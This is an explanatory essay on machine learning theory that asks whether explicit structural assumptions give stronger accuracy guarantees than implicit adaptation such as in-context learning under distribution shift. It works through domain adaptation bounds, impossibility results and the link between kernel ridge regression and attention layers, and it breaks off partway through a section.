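# Do explicit structural priors give stronger guarantees than implicit adaptation under distribution shift?

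## What are explicit structure and implicit adaptation, and what does a guarantee say?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it receives in use. It can occur when a hospital fits a model to last year's patients and applies it to this year's, or when a company trains an image classifier on photographs from three countries and sells it in thirty. Much of machine learning theory assumes that training and test examples come independently from one fixed distribution. When that assumption fails, the theory's guarantees about accuracy no longer apply.

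There are two broad ways to handle distribution shift. The first is explicit structure, or a structural prior, which is an assumption that a designer builds into the model about what stays fixed when the data change. Examples are that a tumour is still a tumour when the scan is rotated, or that smoking causes lung cancer and not the reverse. The second is implicit adaptation, in which the model adjusts to the new data using a procedure it learned in training, whose assumptions nobody wrote down. A familiar example is a large language model that reads five solved problems in its prompt and then solves a sixth.

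### One formula for both

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a review covering classical statistics and large pretrained models, describes both approaches with one formula. Let c be the context, the information available to the model about the present situation, such as the patient's hospital, the date, or the examples in a prompt. The model maps c to parameters θ(c) and then predicts the output for an input x as f(x; θ(c)). An ordinary model is the special case in which θ is the same for every c.

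In explicit methods somebody writes the map from c to θ(c) down. The standard example is the varying-coefficient model. Linear regression predicts y as a weighted sum of the inputs, with fixed weights. The varying-coefficient model lets each weight depend on the context:

y = β₁(c)x₁ + … + βₚ(c)xₚ + ε

Here ε is noise with mean zero. Fan and Zhang (2008), in *Statistical methods with varying coefficient models*, credit the model to Cleveland, Grosse and Shyu (1991). One of their examples is infant mortality in China. The usual regression assumes that each risk factor has the same effect throughout the period, which is hard to believe because China has changed so much since 1949. Cheng and Zhang (2007) let the effects vary with time and found that they did vary.

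The model assumes that the inputs combine linearly in any one context and that the coefficients change smoothly as the context changes. Smoothness makes estimation possible because observations from nearby contexts have similar coefficients. To estimate the coefficients at a context u, the analyst runs a weighted regression in which observations close to u count most and those farther away than a bandwidth h don't count. For large samples, Fan and Zhang give a bias proportional to h² times the curvature of the coefficient function and a variance proportional to 1/(n·h·f(u)), where n is the number of observations and f(u) is the density of the data around u. Doubling the bandwidth therefore quadruples the bias and halves the variance.

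An error formula with stated conditions is roughly what we hope to get from an explicit assumption, and the conditions also show where the formula stops helping. If a new law changes the coefficients overnight, their curvature is undefined at that point and the bias formula doesn't apply. If u is a date in the future, there are no data there, so f(u) is zero and the variance formula divides by zero. Forecasting beyond the data takes a stronger assumption. *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* describes a very rigid one, in which the intercept changes linearly with calendar time and every other coefficient stays fixed.

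In implicit methods, no one specifies the map from c to θ(c). A network with fixed weights can take the context c as part of its input, and its internal computation can make the effect of x on the output depend on c. With in-context learning, the prompt contains k worked examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ), and a new input, and the model outputs the most probable y given the prompt. θ(c) exists only in the sense that the network behaves as if it had particular parameters for that prompt. Test-time adaptation changes the weights, using data that arrive after deployment, usually without labels.

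Implicit methods still have assumptions. An in-context learner's response to a prompt depends on the distribution of tasks in its training, called its pretraining prior. This prior plays the same role as the smoothness assumption in the varying-coefficient model, but it is a property of a training corpus, and nobody can state it explicitly and check it.

The line between the two approaches is also blurry. Yao and colleagues count a deep network as explicit if it outputs the coefficients of a small linear model, because those coefficients can be inspected, even though the network assumes almost nothing about how they vary with c. They also prove that, in one linear setting, the explicit and implicit approaches lead to the same form of estimator. Guarantees depend on how much the written assumption rules out.

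### The open question

Yao and colleagues list the benefits of explicit structure among the field's open problems. They write that implicit adaptation is highly flexible, but conjecture that explicit structure "may provide stronger guarantees of robustness and generalization under distribution shift".

They expect it to hold where prior knowledge of the domain is reliable, where data are scarce, or where safety constraints limit what a system can do. They also consider structure promising when the layout of the contexts is known (such as neighbouring regions on a map), when a designer wants to suppress spurious correlations, and when somebody has to audit the explanations. The drawbacks they list are extra annotation work, more settings to tune, and possibly lower accuracy on data that resemble the training data. They want systematic comparisons under covariate shift, concept drift, long-tail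 distributions and adversarial correlations.

The claim depends heavily on the word "reliable". The same review also concedes that a wrong structural assumption can severely limit both performance and generalisation, so a fair comparison has to include assumptions that are false for the data as well as true ones.

### Four kinds of shift

Any joint distribution of inputs and outputs splits into P(x), how often each input occurs, and P(y|x), how the output depends on the input.

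In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of a dog sitting in front of grass, then tested on a photograph of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still "dog", but the pixels are unlike anything in the training set.

In concept drift P(y|x) itself changes over time. Tamang and colleagues mention models that predict electricity demand from past usage times, temperature and humidity, and that fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads. A hot, bright afternoon used to mean heavy demand on the grid. Once half the street has solar panels, the same afternoon may mean very little. (Their own term for a changed P(y|x) is semantic shift, and they apply it mainly to new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats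 and dogs.)

A long-tail distribution has many classes or situations that are each rare. For example, a family doctor sees colds every day but sees any particular rare disease perhaps once in a career. Rare cases barely affect average accuracy, so a model can miss all of them and still score well, even when the data is distributed the same way in training and in use. Distribution shift in the strict sense occurs when the mix of cases changes, such as when a model trained on a family doctor's patients is used in a specialist clinic.

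An adversarial correlation, which need not involve an adversary, is an association between a feature and the label that holds in training and then weakens or reverses. Suppose doctors at one hospital order more blood tests for sicker patients, so the number of tests predicts severity. Another hospital transfers its sickest patients before testing them, so more tests there suggest a less severe illness.

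These categories overlap. A reversed correlation changes P(y|x) if x includes the number of tests, but may be no shift for a model that doesn't use that number as input.

### A worked example with two features

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019), which covers predictors that hold across many sources of data, uses a small system of equations in which one input is a cause of the target and the other is an effect. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turns this system into a benchmark problem in which the map from causes to target is the same in every environment but the map from target to effects changes. In the simplified version below, a sign flips between training and test.

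Y = X₁ + N₁
X₂ = aY + N₂

X₁, N₁ and N₂ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. X₁ can stand for exposure to a pollutant, Y for severity of illness and X₂ for the number of tests, each measured from its average. The number a then represents the hospital's testing policy, with a = 1 in training and a = −1 at test time.

Ordinary regression predicts Y from both features. In training, X₁ has variance 1, Y has variance 2 and X₂ has variance 3. X₁ has covariance 1 with both X₂ and Y, and X₂ has covariance 2 with Y. The least-squares weights b₁ and b₂ solve b₁ + b₂ = 1 and b₁ + 3b₂ = 2, so both are 0.5. The prediction error is Y − 0.5X₁ − 0.5X₂. Substituting Y = X₁ + N₁ and X₂ = Y + N₂ reduces this to 0.5N₁ − 0.5N₂, which has variance 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

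At the second hospital, X₂ = −Y + N₂. The same weights now give an error of 1.5Y − 0.5X₁ − 0.5N₂, which equals X₁ + 1.5N₁ − 0.5N₂ and has variance 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5. That is worse than predicting average severity for every patient, which gives an error variance of 2 (the variance of Y). More training data from the first hospital would not help, because 0.5 is the correct weight on X₂ there.

In the simplest form of explicit structure, a designer asserts that the equation for Y is stable, that the equation for X₂ isn't, and that the model should therefore use X₁ alone. The prediction is X₁ and the error is N₁, which has variance 1 at both hospitals because the prediction doesn't depend on a. That is twice the attainable error at the first hospital, but the model avoids a very large error at the second.

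Finally, suppose we refit the regression on n patients from the second hospital whose severity is known. The best weights there are 0.5 and −0.5, again with error variance 0.5, but estimating them from n examples adds error. Given the sampled inputs, the estimated weights have error covariance 0.5(XᵀX)⁻¹, where X is the n × 2 matrix of inputs. For normal inputs with covariance matrix Σ, the average of (XᵀX)⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹/(n − 3). The expected extra prediction error is the trace of the product of Σ and the weights' average error covariance, so Σ cancels and leaves 0.5 × 2/(n − 3). The total expected error is 0.5(1 + 2/(n − 3)).

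| Predictor | Error in training (a = 1) | Error at test (a = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both features, weights from training | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| Both features, refitted on 4 test labels | – | 1.5 |
| Refitted on 5 | – | 1 |
| Refitted on 6 | – | 0.83 |
| Refitted on 10 | – | 0.64 |
| Refitted on 50 | – | 0.52 |

Which method does better depends on how many labels are available from the new hospital. With none, the structural rule has an error of 1 and the trained regression has an error of 3.5. Refitting does better from the sixth label onwards, while the structural rule's error stays at 1 however many labels arrive. Refitting is only a rough approximation of implicit adaptation. A network trained on hospitals with both policies could do better with fewer examples, because it would only need to identify which of two signs applies.

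Unlabelled patients are enough to show that a sign has flipped, because the covariance of X₁ and X₂ equals a. An analyst who trusts the equation for Y can infer that a = −1 and switch to the weights 0.5 and −0.5 without any labels. An analyst who doesn't trust it can't tell which weights to use. Suppose the flip had happened in the other equation, so that Y = −X₁ + N₁ and X₂ = Y + N₂. The inputs would have exactly the same distribution as at the second hospital, but the best weights would be −0.5 and 0.5. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two cases. Correct structure can therefore replace labels, but assuming the wrong structure can lead to large errors. In this last case, the rule that uses X₁ alone has an error of 5.

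### What a guarantee promises

A guarantee is a theorem that some measure of error stays below a certain number if the data satisfy certain conditions. The measure is usually based on risk, the expected loss of a predictor (in the example, its mean squared error). Calling a guarantee "stronger" means little without specifying which measure it bounds, and four measures are common.

A worst-case guarantee specifies a set of shifts and bounds the largest risk across them. If the set is a = 1 and a = −1, using X₁ alone has a worst-case risk of 1, and no fixed linear rule does better. A rule with weights b₁ and b₂ has an average risk of 1 + (1 − b₁)² + 3b₂² over the two signs, which is at least 1, and its worst-case risk can't be lower than its average. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) pursue the most ambitious version, seeking the predictor with the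 smallest worst-case risk when some features keep a fixed relation to the label and the rest may shift arbitrarily. A worst-case guarantee doesn't cover shifts outside its set, such as the flipped equation for Y. It also doesn't protect accuracy under ordinary conditions, where an error of 0.5 was available.

A guarantee that bounds the increase in risk under shift also needs to bound the risk itself. Yao and colleagues propose scoring robustness by the largest increase in a predictor's risk, over a stated family of shifts, above its risk on the unshifted test distribution. If the first hospital supplies the unshifted data, regression on both features scores 3 and regression on X₁ alone scores 0, the best possible. But predicting average severity for everyone also scores 0, because it is equally bad everywhere. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly note that a regression on no features is trivially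 invariant.

An average-risk guarantee bounds the mean risk over a distribution of tasks. If 95% of hospitals have a = 1 and the rest have a = −1, regression on both features averages 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 3.5 = 0.65. That is lower than the structural rule's 1, but patients at 5% of hospitals get predictions with an error of 3.5. Regression has the lower average as long as more than five sixths of hospitals have a = 1. Most theoretical guarantees for in-context learning are of this kind, and *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) points out that they often implicitly assume that test tasks follow the pretraining distribution. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, relax this assumption by letting the test tasks follow another distribution, as long as its chi-squared divergence from a component of the pretraining prior stays under a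 limit. Their guarantee still bounds only the mean risk, and it doesn't cover truly new kinds of task, because the divergence is infinite if the test distribution includes a kind of task to which the component gives no probability.

A regret guarantee applies to a sequence of rounds. In each round the learner commits to a decision, sees the loss and updates. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best single decision in hindsight. Online gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little after every round, has regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, even if an opponent picks the losses (from a suitably well-behaved class). Low regret doesn't ensure low loss, because the best single decision may itself be poor. If the hospital's policy alternates daily between a = 1 and a = −1, the best fixed linear rule is X₁ alone, with error 1, while a forecaster who knew each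 day's policy would achieve 0.5. The guarantee also allows large losses in individual rounds. A regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds averages 0.01 per round, but it could come from 40 rounds with a loss of 3.5 where 1 was possible. The learner also needs feedback after each round, which isn't available in a deployment without labels.

A coverage guarantee says that the true value falls inside the predicted interval at least, for example, 90% of the time. It doesn't limit the interval's width, so an interval from minus to plus infinity would satisfy it. Coverage is also usually averaged over the population. Intervals can miss every patient in a group that makes up 5% of the total and still reach 90% overall if they cover 94.7% of everyone else. The guarantee also depends on the data distribution staying the same. At the first hospital, a 90% interval around the two-feature prediction extends 1.16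 either side. At the second hospital, the same interval contains the true value only about 47% of the time. An interval around the X₁ prediction must extend 1.64 either side, making it about 41% wider, but it covers 90% at both hospitals.

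## Can any method have a guarantee without assuming something about the shift?

Each of these guarantees holds only for shifts someone has specified. A more useful theorem would bound the error at a new hospital using only the data available to an analyst: labelled records from the old hospital and unlabelled records from the new one. Learning theorists call this problem unsupervised domain adaptation. They call the training distribution the source and the test distribution the target.

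### The domain adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard result. Let H be a set of candidate classifiers, such as all linear ones. For every h in H:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

The source error is how often h is wrong on the distribution that supplied its training data.

The term d is a divergence between the source and target input distributions. Any two classifiers in H disagree with each other at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs, and ½d is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. Measuring d requires no labels, because it compares classifiers only with each other.

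The last term, λ, is the joint error of the best single classifier, h*. A classifier's joint error is its source error plus its target error, and h* is the candidate with the smallest joint error.

Suppose h is wrong on 5% of source cases, ½d is 0.2, and h* is wrong on 4% of source cases and 6% of target cases, so λ is 0.1. The bound on h's target error is then 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.35. To see why, note that h and h* can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most 9% of cases. They disagree at most 20 percentage points more often on the target, so on at most 29% of cases. Since h is wrong on the target only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong, its target error is at most 29% + 6% = 35%.

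Estimating d from samples adds another term to the bound, which depends on the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 10 and 95% confidence, this term is about 0.07 with a million unlabelled examples from each domain. With 10,000 it is more than 0.5, which makes the bound useless.

More data fixes that problem but doesn't help with λ, which includes the target error of h* and so depends on target labels that nobody has. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on one group of users' email and applied to a new user's. They expect it to transfer because people generally agree on what spam is, but unlabelled email can't confirm that assumption.

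### Two worlds with the same data

The following example shows why a cleverer method can't get around this. A hospital has labelled records of patients under 60 and wants predictions for patients over 60. Each record gives the patient's age and whether a blood marker is high or low. In World A, a high marker means disease and a low marker means good health at every age. In World B, the same is true under 60, but the meanings are reversed over 60.

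The training data and the older patients' unlabelled records are identical in the two worlds, so any method makes the same predictions in both. Every older patient has opposite labels in the two worlds, so each prediction is right in exactly one of them. The method's two error rates therefore add up to 1, and at least one of them is ½ or more. If the method uses random numbers, the same holds for its expected error rates. Tossing a coin for each patient gives an expected error rate of ½ in both worlds, and no method has a better worst case.

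The example also shows why λ can't be estimated. Suppose H contains only rules based on the marker, the chosen rule makes no errors on younger patients, and the marker is high equally often at all ages. Then the source error and d are zero in both worlds, but λ is 0 in World A and 1 in World B.

The argument applies to any method, including a causal model, a network with a built-in symmetry, a transformer with a prompt and a model that updates its weights on the older patients' records. It also holds for a model pretrained on a huge corpus, as long as the corpus is the same in both worlds. If a designer assumes that the marker means the same thing at every age, the method's error is 0 in World A and 1 in World B, so the assumption gives a guarantee only because it rules out World B.

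### Which common assumptions are enough?

Covariate shift is the assumption researchers most often make here, and it holds in both worlds. Age is one of the inputs and no patient is both under and over 60, so P(y|x) doesn't change for any x. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that covariate shift is not sufficient even when either d or λ is also known to be small.

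A small d does not guarantee a low target error, even when covariate shift holds and the source error is 0. Suppose 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line alternate between source and target, and every source point has the label 0. The candidate classifiers are thresholds, which predict 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Any interval contains almost the same share of the source points as of the target points, so ½d is only 0.001. Covariate shift holds whether the target points are all labelled 0 or all labelled 1, because no point belongs to both domains. If they are all labelled 1, the classifier that always predicts 0 has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1. The bound is still correct, because λ is 0.999.

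For small λ, let the source inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the label 1 everywhere except between 0.7 and 0.9. Let all the target inputs lie above 0.9. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7, which gives the wrong answer only for the top tenth of the source. If the target labels there are 1, ordinary training gets every target case wrong. If they are 0, it gets every case right. λ is at most 0.2 either way, and shrinking the regions tenfold brings it down to 0.02. (As described, the second case breaks covariate shift, but alternating source and target points in the top region restores it.)

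The same example shows a risk of a popular way to adapt with unlabelled data, which is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the target inputs. Here, reweighting puts all the weight on source examples above 0.9, whose label is 1. Depending on the target labels, reweighting is right on every target case and ordinary training is wrong on every one, or the reverse. The available data are the same either way, so they can't show which method is right.

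The theorems show that, for every method and sample size, some labelling of the target gives the method an error of at least ½ with probability at least ½. By the earlier bound, small d and small λ together are enough for a guarantee, and assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing to it.

These are worst-case results, and labels that alternate from one point to the next seem unlikely in hospital data. Assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes rules them out, but that is a further assumption. Having the same inputs occur in both domains doesn't fully solve the problem either, because samples from a large domain may rarely contain the same point twice. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that the number of samples required can grow without limit as the domain grows, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related.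 They also found settings in which most of the sample can be unlabelled target data, so unlabelled data provably help when the assumptions hold.

### Making the two domains look alike

The bound inspired methods that try to make d small. They transform the inputs into a representation that has the same distribution in both domains, then train a classifier on it with the source labels. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* how these methods can fail.

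In their example, the source inputs lie between −1 and 0, with the label 1 above −½. The target inputs lie between 1 and 2, with the label 1 below 1½. A classifier that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½ is right everywhere. Moving the source inputs up by one and the target inputs down by one makes both sets fill the interval from 0 to 1 and match perfectly. But the source now has the label 1 above ½ and the target has it below ½, so every classifier's source and target error rates add up to 1. The transformation has raised λ from 0 to 1, and an analyst without target labels would see only that the domains now match. Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, independently found a similar failure.

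Different label frequencies make such failures unavoidable. Suppose 10% of patients are ill at the source and 50% at the target. If the representation has the same distribution in both, any classifier on top of it flags the same fraction q of patients in both. Its error is at least the distance from q to 0.1 at the source and from q to 0.5 at the target, and those two distances add up to at least 0.4. Zhao and colleagues proved a general bound that also covers imperfect matching:

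source error + target error ≥ ½(D_Y − D_Z)²

D_Y and D_Z are the Jensen–Shannon distances between the two label distributions and between the two representation distributions. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and the bound applies when D_Y is at least as large as D_Z. The bound is loose. It gives about 0.07 instead of 0.4 in the hospital example, and 0 in the paper's own example because half the labels are 1 in both domains.

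They also trained such a method on three digit-image datasets with different label frequencies. In the four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theorem but doesn't prove that the different label frequencies caused the decline.

### Recent refinements

Newer work has tightened the bound without removing λ. A model trained to nearly the lowest possible source error has a target error of at most that lowest error, plus λ, plus a discrepancy similar to ½d. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the lowest source error from this sum, apart from an arbitrarily small remainder. With a lowest source error of 0.04, a λ of 0.1 and a discrepancy of 0.2, the bound falls from 0.34 to 0.3.

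He compares the predictor with every candidate at once. Suppose that, for every f in H, the predictor disagrees with f on target inputs no more often than f is wrong on the source. Then its disagreement with h* on target inputs is at most the source error of h*. Adding the target error of h* gives λ, so the predictor's target error is at most λ. The condition doesn't involve target labels, so an algorithm can aim for it directly. The discrepancy enters the bound when the algorithm meets the condition only on source inputs.

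In testable learning with distribution shift, another recent approach, the learner may refuse to give a predictor. It must give one if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, and any predictor it gives must have a target error within a bound that still includes λ. Refusal helps when the shift is visible in the inputs. For example, a learner that sees ages can refuse because the new patients are all over 60. If the records contain only the marker, and the marker is high equally often at all ages, the learner has to give a predictor in both worlds. In World B, that predictor can be wrong on every patient and still satisfy the guarantee, because λ is 1.

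### Three ways out

One way to get a guarantee is to assume what stays fixed under the shift. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) notes that well-chosen assumptions can give useful bounds where none would otherwise exist. A common assumption is that an illness looks the same everywhere and only its frequency changes. Suppose a test flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones at both an old hospital and a new one, and flags 42% of all patients at the new one. Let p be the fraction of patients at the new hospital who are ill. Then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.42, so an analyst can work out that p = 0.4 without any labels from the new hospital.

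A doctor can read that assumption and dispute it. For example, patients may reach the new hospital at a later stage, when the test detects all of them, and the correct figure would then be 36%. The data can sometimes refute the assumption too, because a flag rate below 10% or above 90% would contradict it. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that assumptions in this field should be "user friendly", so that a domain expert can judge whether they hold.

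Some written assumptions fail that test. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses models that update themselves by minimising a proxy loss, which is computed without labels. It assumes that the inner product of the proxy loss's gradient and the true loss's gradient g is at least α‖g‖² − ζ, where α is positive and ζ allows for imperfect alignment. If the true loss is the expected error, Worlds A and B have the same proxy gradient but opposite true gradients, because their errors add up to 1. Adding the two worlds' conditions gives 0 ≥ 2α‖g‖² − 2ζ, so both can hold only if ζ is at least α‖g‖², which is loose enough to allow updates that increase the error. With a smaller ζ, the assumption can hold in at most one of the worlds, and checking whether it holds requires target labels. The paper's theorems also measure error relative to the best model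 for the proxy loss, which may be inaccurate.

Another way to get a guarantee is to assume that test tasks resemble pretraining tasks. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) replaces the worst case with a known probability distribution over sources, targets and labelling rules, and derives the best possible learner for it. If World A has probability 0.9, the best learner predicts as if it were in World A and has an average error of 0.1. If the worlds are equally likely, no learner has an average error below 0.5.

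For a large pretrained model, the prior is much harder to dispute. The doctor would have to object that the corpus contains too few tasks in which a marker's meaning changes with age. Nobody has counted those tasks, and a count wouldn't show how much the network learned from them. A model pretrained on simulated tasks is an exception, because people can read the simulator's code.

The remaining option is to obtain labels from the new distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues study training that gives weight α to error on labelled target data and 1 − α to error on source data (this α is unrelated to the one above). The weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). In the first numerical example ½d + λ is 0.3, so a weight of 0.8 reduces this bound to 0.06. However, a higher weight also makes the model depend more on a small sample of labelled target data.

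With enough labels, the source data become unnecessary. *Rural Readiness* (2026) includes a bound for the case in which some candidate makes no errors on the target. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates. Any candidate with a target error rate above 5% agrees with n random target labels with probability below 0.95ⁿ, so 194 labels are enough to eliminate all such candidates with 95% confidence. The labels have to come from the target. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that a model trained only in calm periods and used in a crisis has a minimum excess risk that no amount of calm data reduces. This minimum falls only as crisis data arrive, in proportion to one over the square root of the effective sample size.

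In the two-world example, one labelled patient over 60 is enough to tell which world we are in, because there are only two possibilities. Five yes-or-no labels can divide 1,000 candidates into at most 32 groups. Five worked examples from a new hospital therefore give an in-context learner some of the missing information, but it still depends on its pretraining prior to choose among the remaining candidates.

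## Do the two approaches compute different things, and does forcing the structure help?

In one simple setting, a model given an assumption by its designer and a network that learns one from its training data use the same formula to make a prediction from a few examples. Yao and colleagues prove that both approaches amount to kernel ridge regression, which predicts a weighted sum of the known outputs. The weights come from a kernel, a score for how similar two cases are.

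### From varying coefficients to a kernel

Suppose the weights of a varying-coefficient model are linear in a few chosen features of the context, φ(c), such as a constant and the date. The weights are then θ(c) = Bφ(c), where B is a matrix of unknown coefficients. The prediction is the sum of Bⱼₖxⱼφₖ(c) over every input j and context feature k.

Each unknown coefficient multiplies one product xⱼφₖ(c), so this is an ordinary linear regression on those products. Yao and colleagues call the list of products the joint features, ψ. Two inputs and two context features give four products, and so four coefficients.

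Ridge regression chooses the coefficients that minimise the squared error on the examples plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty keeps the coefficients small, so that they follow the noise less. It also restricts the form of the solution. If we treat the coefficients as a vector β, any part of β at right angles to every example's joint features leaves the fitted values unchanged but adds to the penalty. The best β has no such part, so it must be a weighted sum of the examples' feature vectors. To predict a new case, we then need only the inner product of its joint features with those of each example. This inner product is the kernel:

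k((x, c), (x′, c′)) = ⟨x, x′⟩ · ⟨φ(c), φ(c′)⟩

It multiplies the similarity of the inputs by the similarity of the contexts. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of examples, k the list of kernel values between the new case and each example, and y the list of known outputs. The prediction is

ŷ = kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

where I is the identity matrix. Each known output gets a weight from the list (K + λI)⁻¹k, which doesn't depend on the outputs themselves.

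### What a linear attention layer computes

Attention is the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input. An attention layer multiplies the new case's features by one matrix to get a query, and each example's features by two others to get a key and a value. It scores each example by the inner product of the query and the key, then sums the values, weighted by the scores. Linear attention omits the exponential function that ordinary attention applies to the scores before this sum.

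In the simpler half of Yao and colleagues' proof, the three attention matrices are fixed. If the layer doesn't normalise its scores, its output for a new case is Aψ, where A is a fixed matrix. Fitting a linear readout to these outputs by ridge regression is the same calculation as before, with Aψ in place of ψ, so the kernel is ⟨Aψ, Aψ′⟩. Earlier training determines A, whereas the designer of a varying-coefficient model chooses the features by hand. In the other half of the proof, the attention matrices are trained too, but the result holds only while the weights stay so close to their starting values that the network's output is nearly linear in them.

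This result covers less than in-context learning. In the proof, the values contain inputs and contexts but not outputs, so the known outputs affect a prediction only through fitting the readout. A frozen network that reads labelled examples in a prompt does not fit a readout.

A different construction does work for a frozen network. If each value contains the example's output, the layer can compute η times the sum of yₐ⟨ψₐ, ψ⟩ over the examples, where η is a constant. This equals the prediction of a linear regression after one step of gradient descent from zero with step size η. Further layers can take further steps, which converge to the ridge solution if there is a ridge penalty and the step size is small enough.

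### Three patients, two kernels

Suppose a hospital has records of one patient from each of the last three years. All three had one unit of exposure to a pollutant, and their illnesses had severities 1, 2 and 3. The hospital wants to predict the severity of illness for a patient with the same exposure next year. Number the years c = −1, 0 and 1, so next year is c = 2, and set λ = 1.

A designer who thinks the effect of exposure changes steadily with time chooses φ(c) = (1, c). All the exposures are 1, so the kernel is 1 + cc′. The rows of K are (2, 1, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 2), and k is (−1, 1, 3). Solving for the weights gives −5/12, 3/12 and 11/12. The prediction is (−5 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 11 × 3)/12, or about 2.83. The latest year has the largest weight and the earliest has a negative weight because the formula extends a trend. The prediction falls short of 4 because the ridge penalty shrinks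 the coefficients.

Now suppose a network learned its kernel from simulated hospitals where the effect never changed over time. The best kernel for those hospitals ignores the date, so it equals 1 for every pair of patients here. Each record gets a weight of 1/4, and the prediction is 1.5.

The table compares the two kernels, assuming each recorded severity includes noise with variance 1. The errors are the expected squared distance from next year's true mean severity.

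| Kernel | Weights on the three years | Error if the effect rises from 1 to 4 | Error if the effect stays at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: 1 + cc′ | −0.42, 0.25, 0.92 | 2.44 | 1.33 |
| Learned: ignores the date | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 6.44 | 0.44 |

Neither kernel is better in general. The chosen kernel can follow a trend, but its larger weights also magnify noise, with no benefit if there is no trend.

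The frozen attention layer gets close to the ridge answer quickly. With the designer's features and a step size of 1/4, one layer gives the weights −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 and predicts 2.5. A second gradient step raises the prediction to 2.75.

### Where a difference in guarantees could come from

Suppose we know that the effect in year c is b₀ + b₁c and that b₀² + b₁² is at most 5. With the chosen kernel, next year's prediction is too low by b₀/4 + 2b₁/3 on average. The square of this is at most (1/16 + 4/9) × 5, or 2.53, and noise adds 1.08, so the expected squared error is at most 3.61. The same calculation for the kernel that ignores the date gives a limit of 20.5.

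Calculating these limits requires knowing the kernel, but it can be done before seeing any severities. The formula is the same, so in this setting any difference in guarantee comes from what people know about the kernel and whether it suits the data. A known kernel can still suit the data poorly, as the limit of 20.5 shows. Both limits also depend on the effect being linear.

Other ways to adapt fit the same scheme. Yao and colleagues show that retrieving only some examples, or sending a case to a specialised part of a network, changes which examples enter the sum and how much each one counts. The rule for selecting and weighting examples can be written by a designer or learned by a network.

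The equivalence relies on squared loss, a linear final step and fixed features. With the logistic loss often used for yes-or-no outcomes, an example's influence depends on the model's current prediction for it, so the formula above no longer gives the weights. If the final step is nonlinear, the effective kernel changes as the parameters change. A deep transformer has many nonlinear steps, so the equivalence holds only approximately, near a particular set of parameter values. Yao and colleagues describe the proposition as expository because it combines standard results.

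### Do trained transformers really do this?

A transformer that can in principle implement these formulas may not learn to do so in training. Yao and colleagues review experiments that tested this by training transformers on simple regression tasks. Akyürek and colleagues (2022) found that transformers can learn to reproduce ridge regression from the examples in a prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) found that training on many regression tasks leads transformers to carry out gradient descent within a forward pass. Garg and colleagues trained transformers on several families of synthetic functions, and Yao and colleagues interpret the results as approximations to kernel smoothing. Reuter and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to approximate full Bayesian posteriors for some common statistical models, with results comparable to those of standard sampling methods.

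*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) studies a task other than regression. Each past token in a sequence has some hidden degree of influence on the next one, and the model must estimate these influences from the prompt. The paper constructs a three-layer transformer that performs exactly one step of mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent, and reports that transformers can solve the task this way.

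These results make it less plausible that in-context learning is a wholly different kind of computation. But they don't show that a trained network has the guarantees of ridge regression, because two predictors can agree on every task that resembles the training tasks and still disagree on others. For example, a gradient step with a fixed step size that suits one input variance can overshoot badly at another.

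### Forcing a transformer to summarise the task

If nobody knows what a transformer has learned, one remedy is to build some structure into it. Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues tested this in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024; ICML 2025).

Each of their tasks has latent variables, hidden quantities that define the task and appear only indirectly in the examples. In linear regression, these are the weights. A transformer could infer the weights and apply them to the new input, or it could compare the new input directly with each example, much as a kernel method does. Mittal and colleagues suspected that comparison was a shortcut that would fail on unfamiliar data. A model that averages nearby examples has none to use when the new input is far from all of them, but inferring the weights would let it extend the line to any distance.

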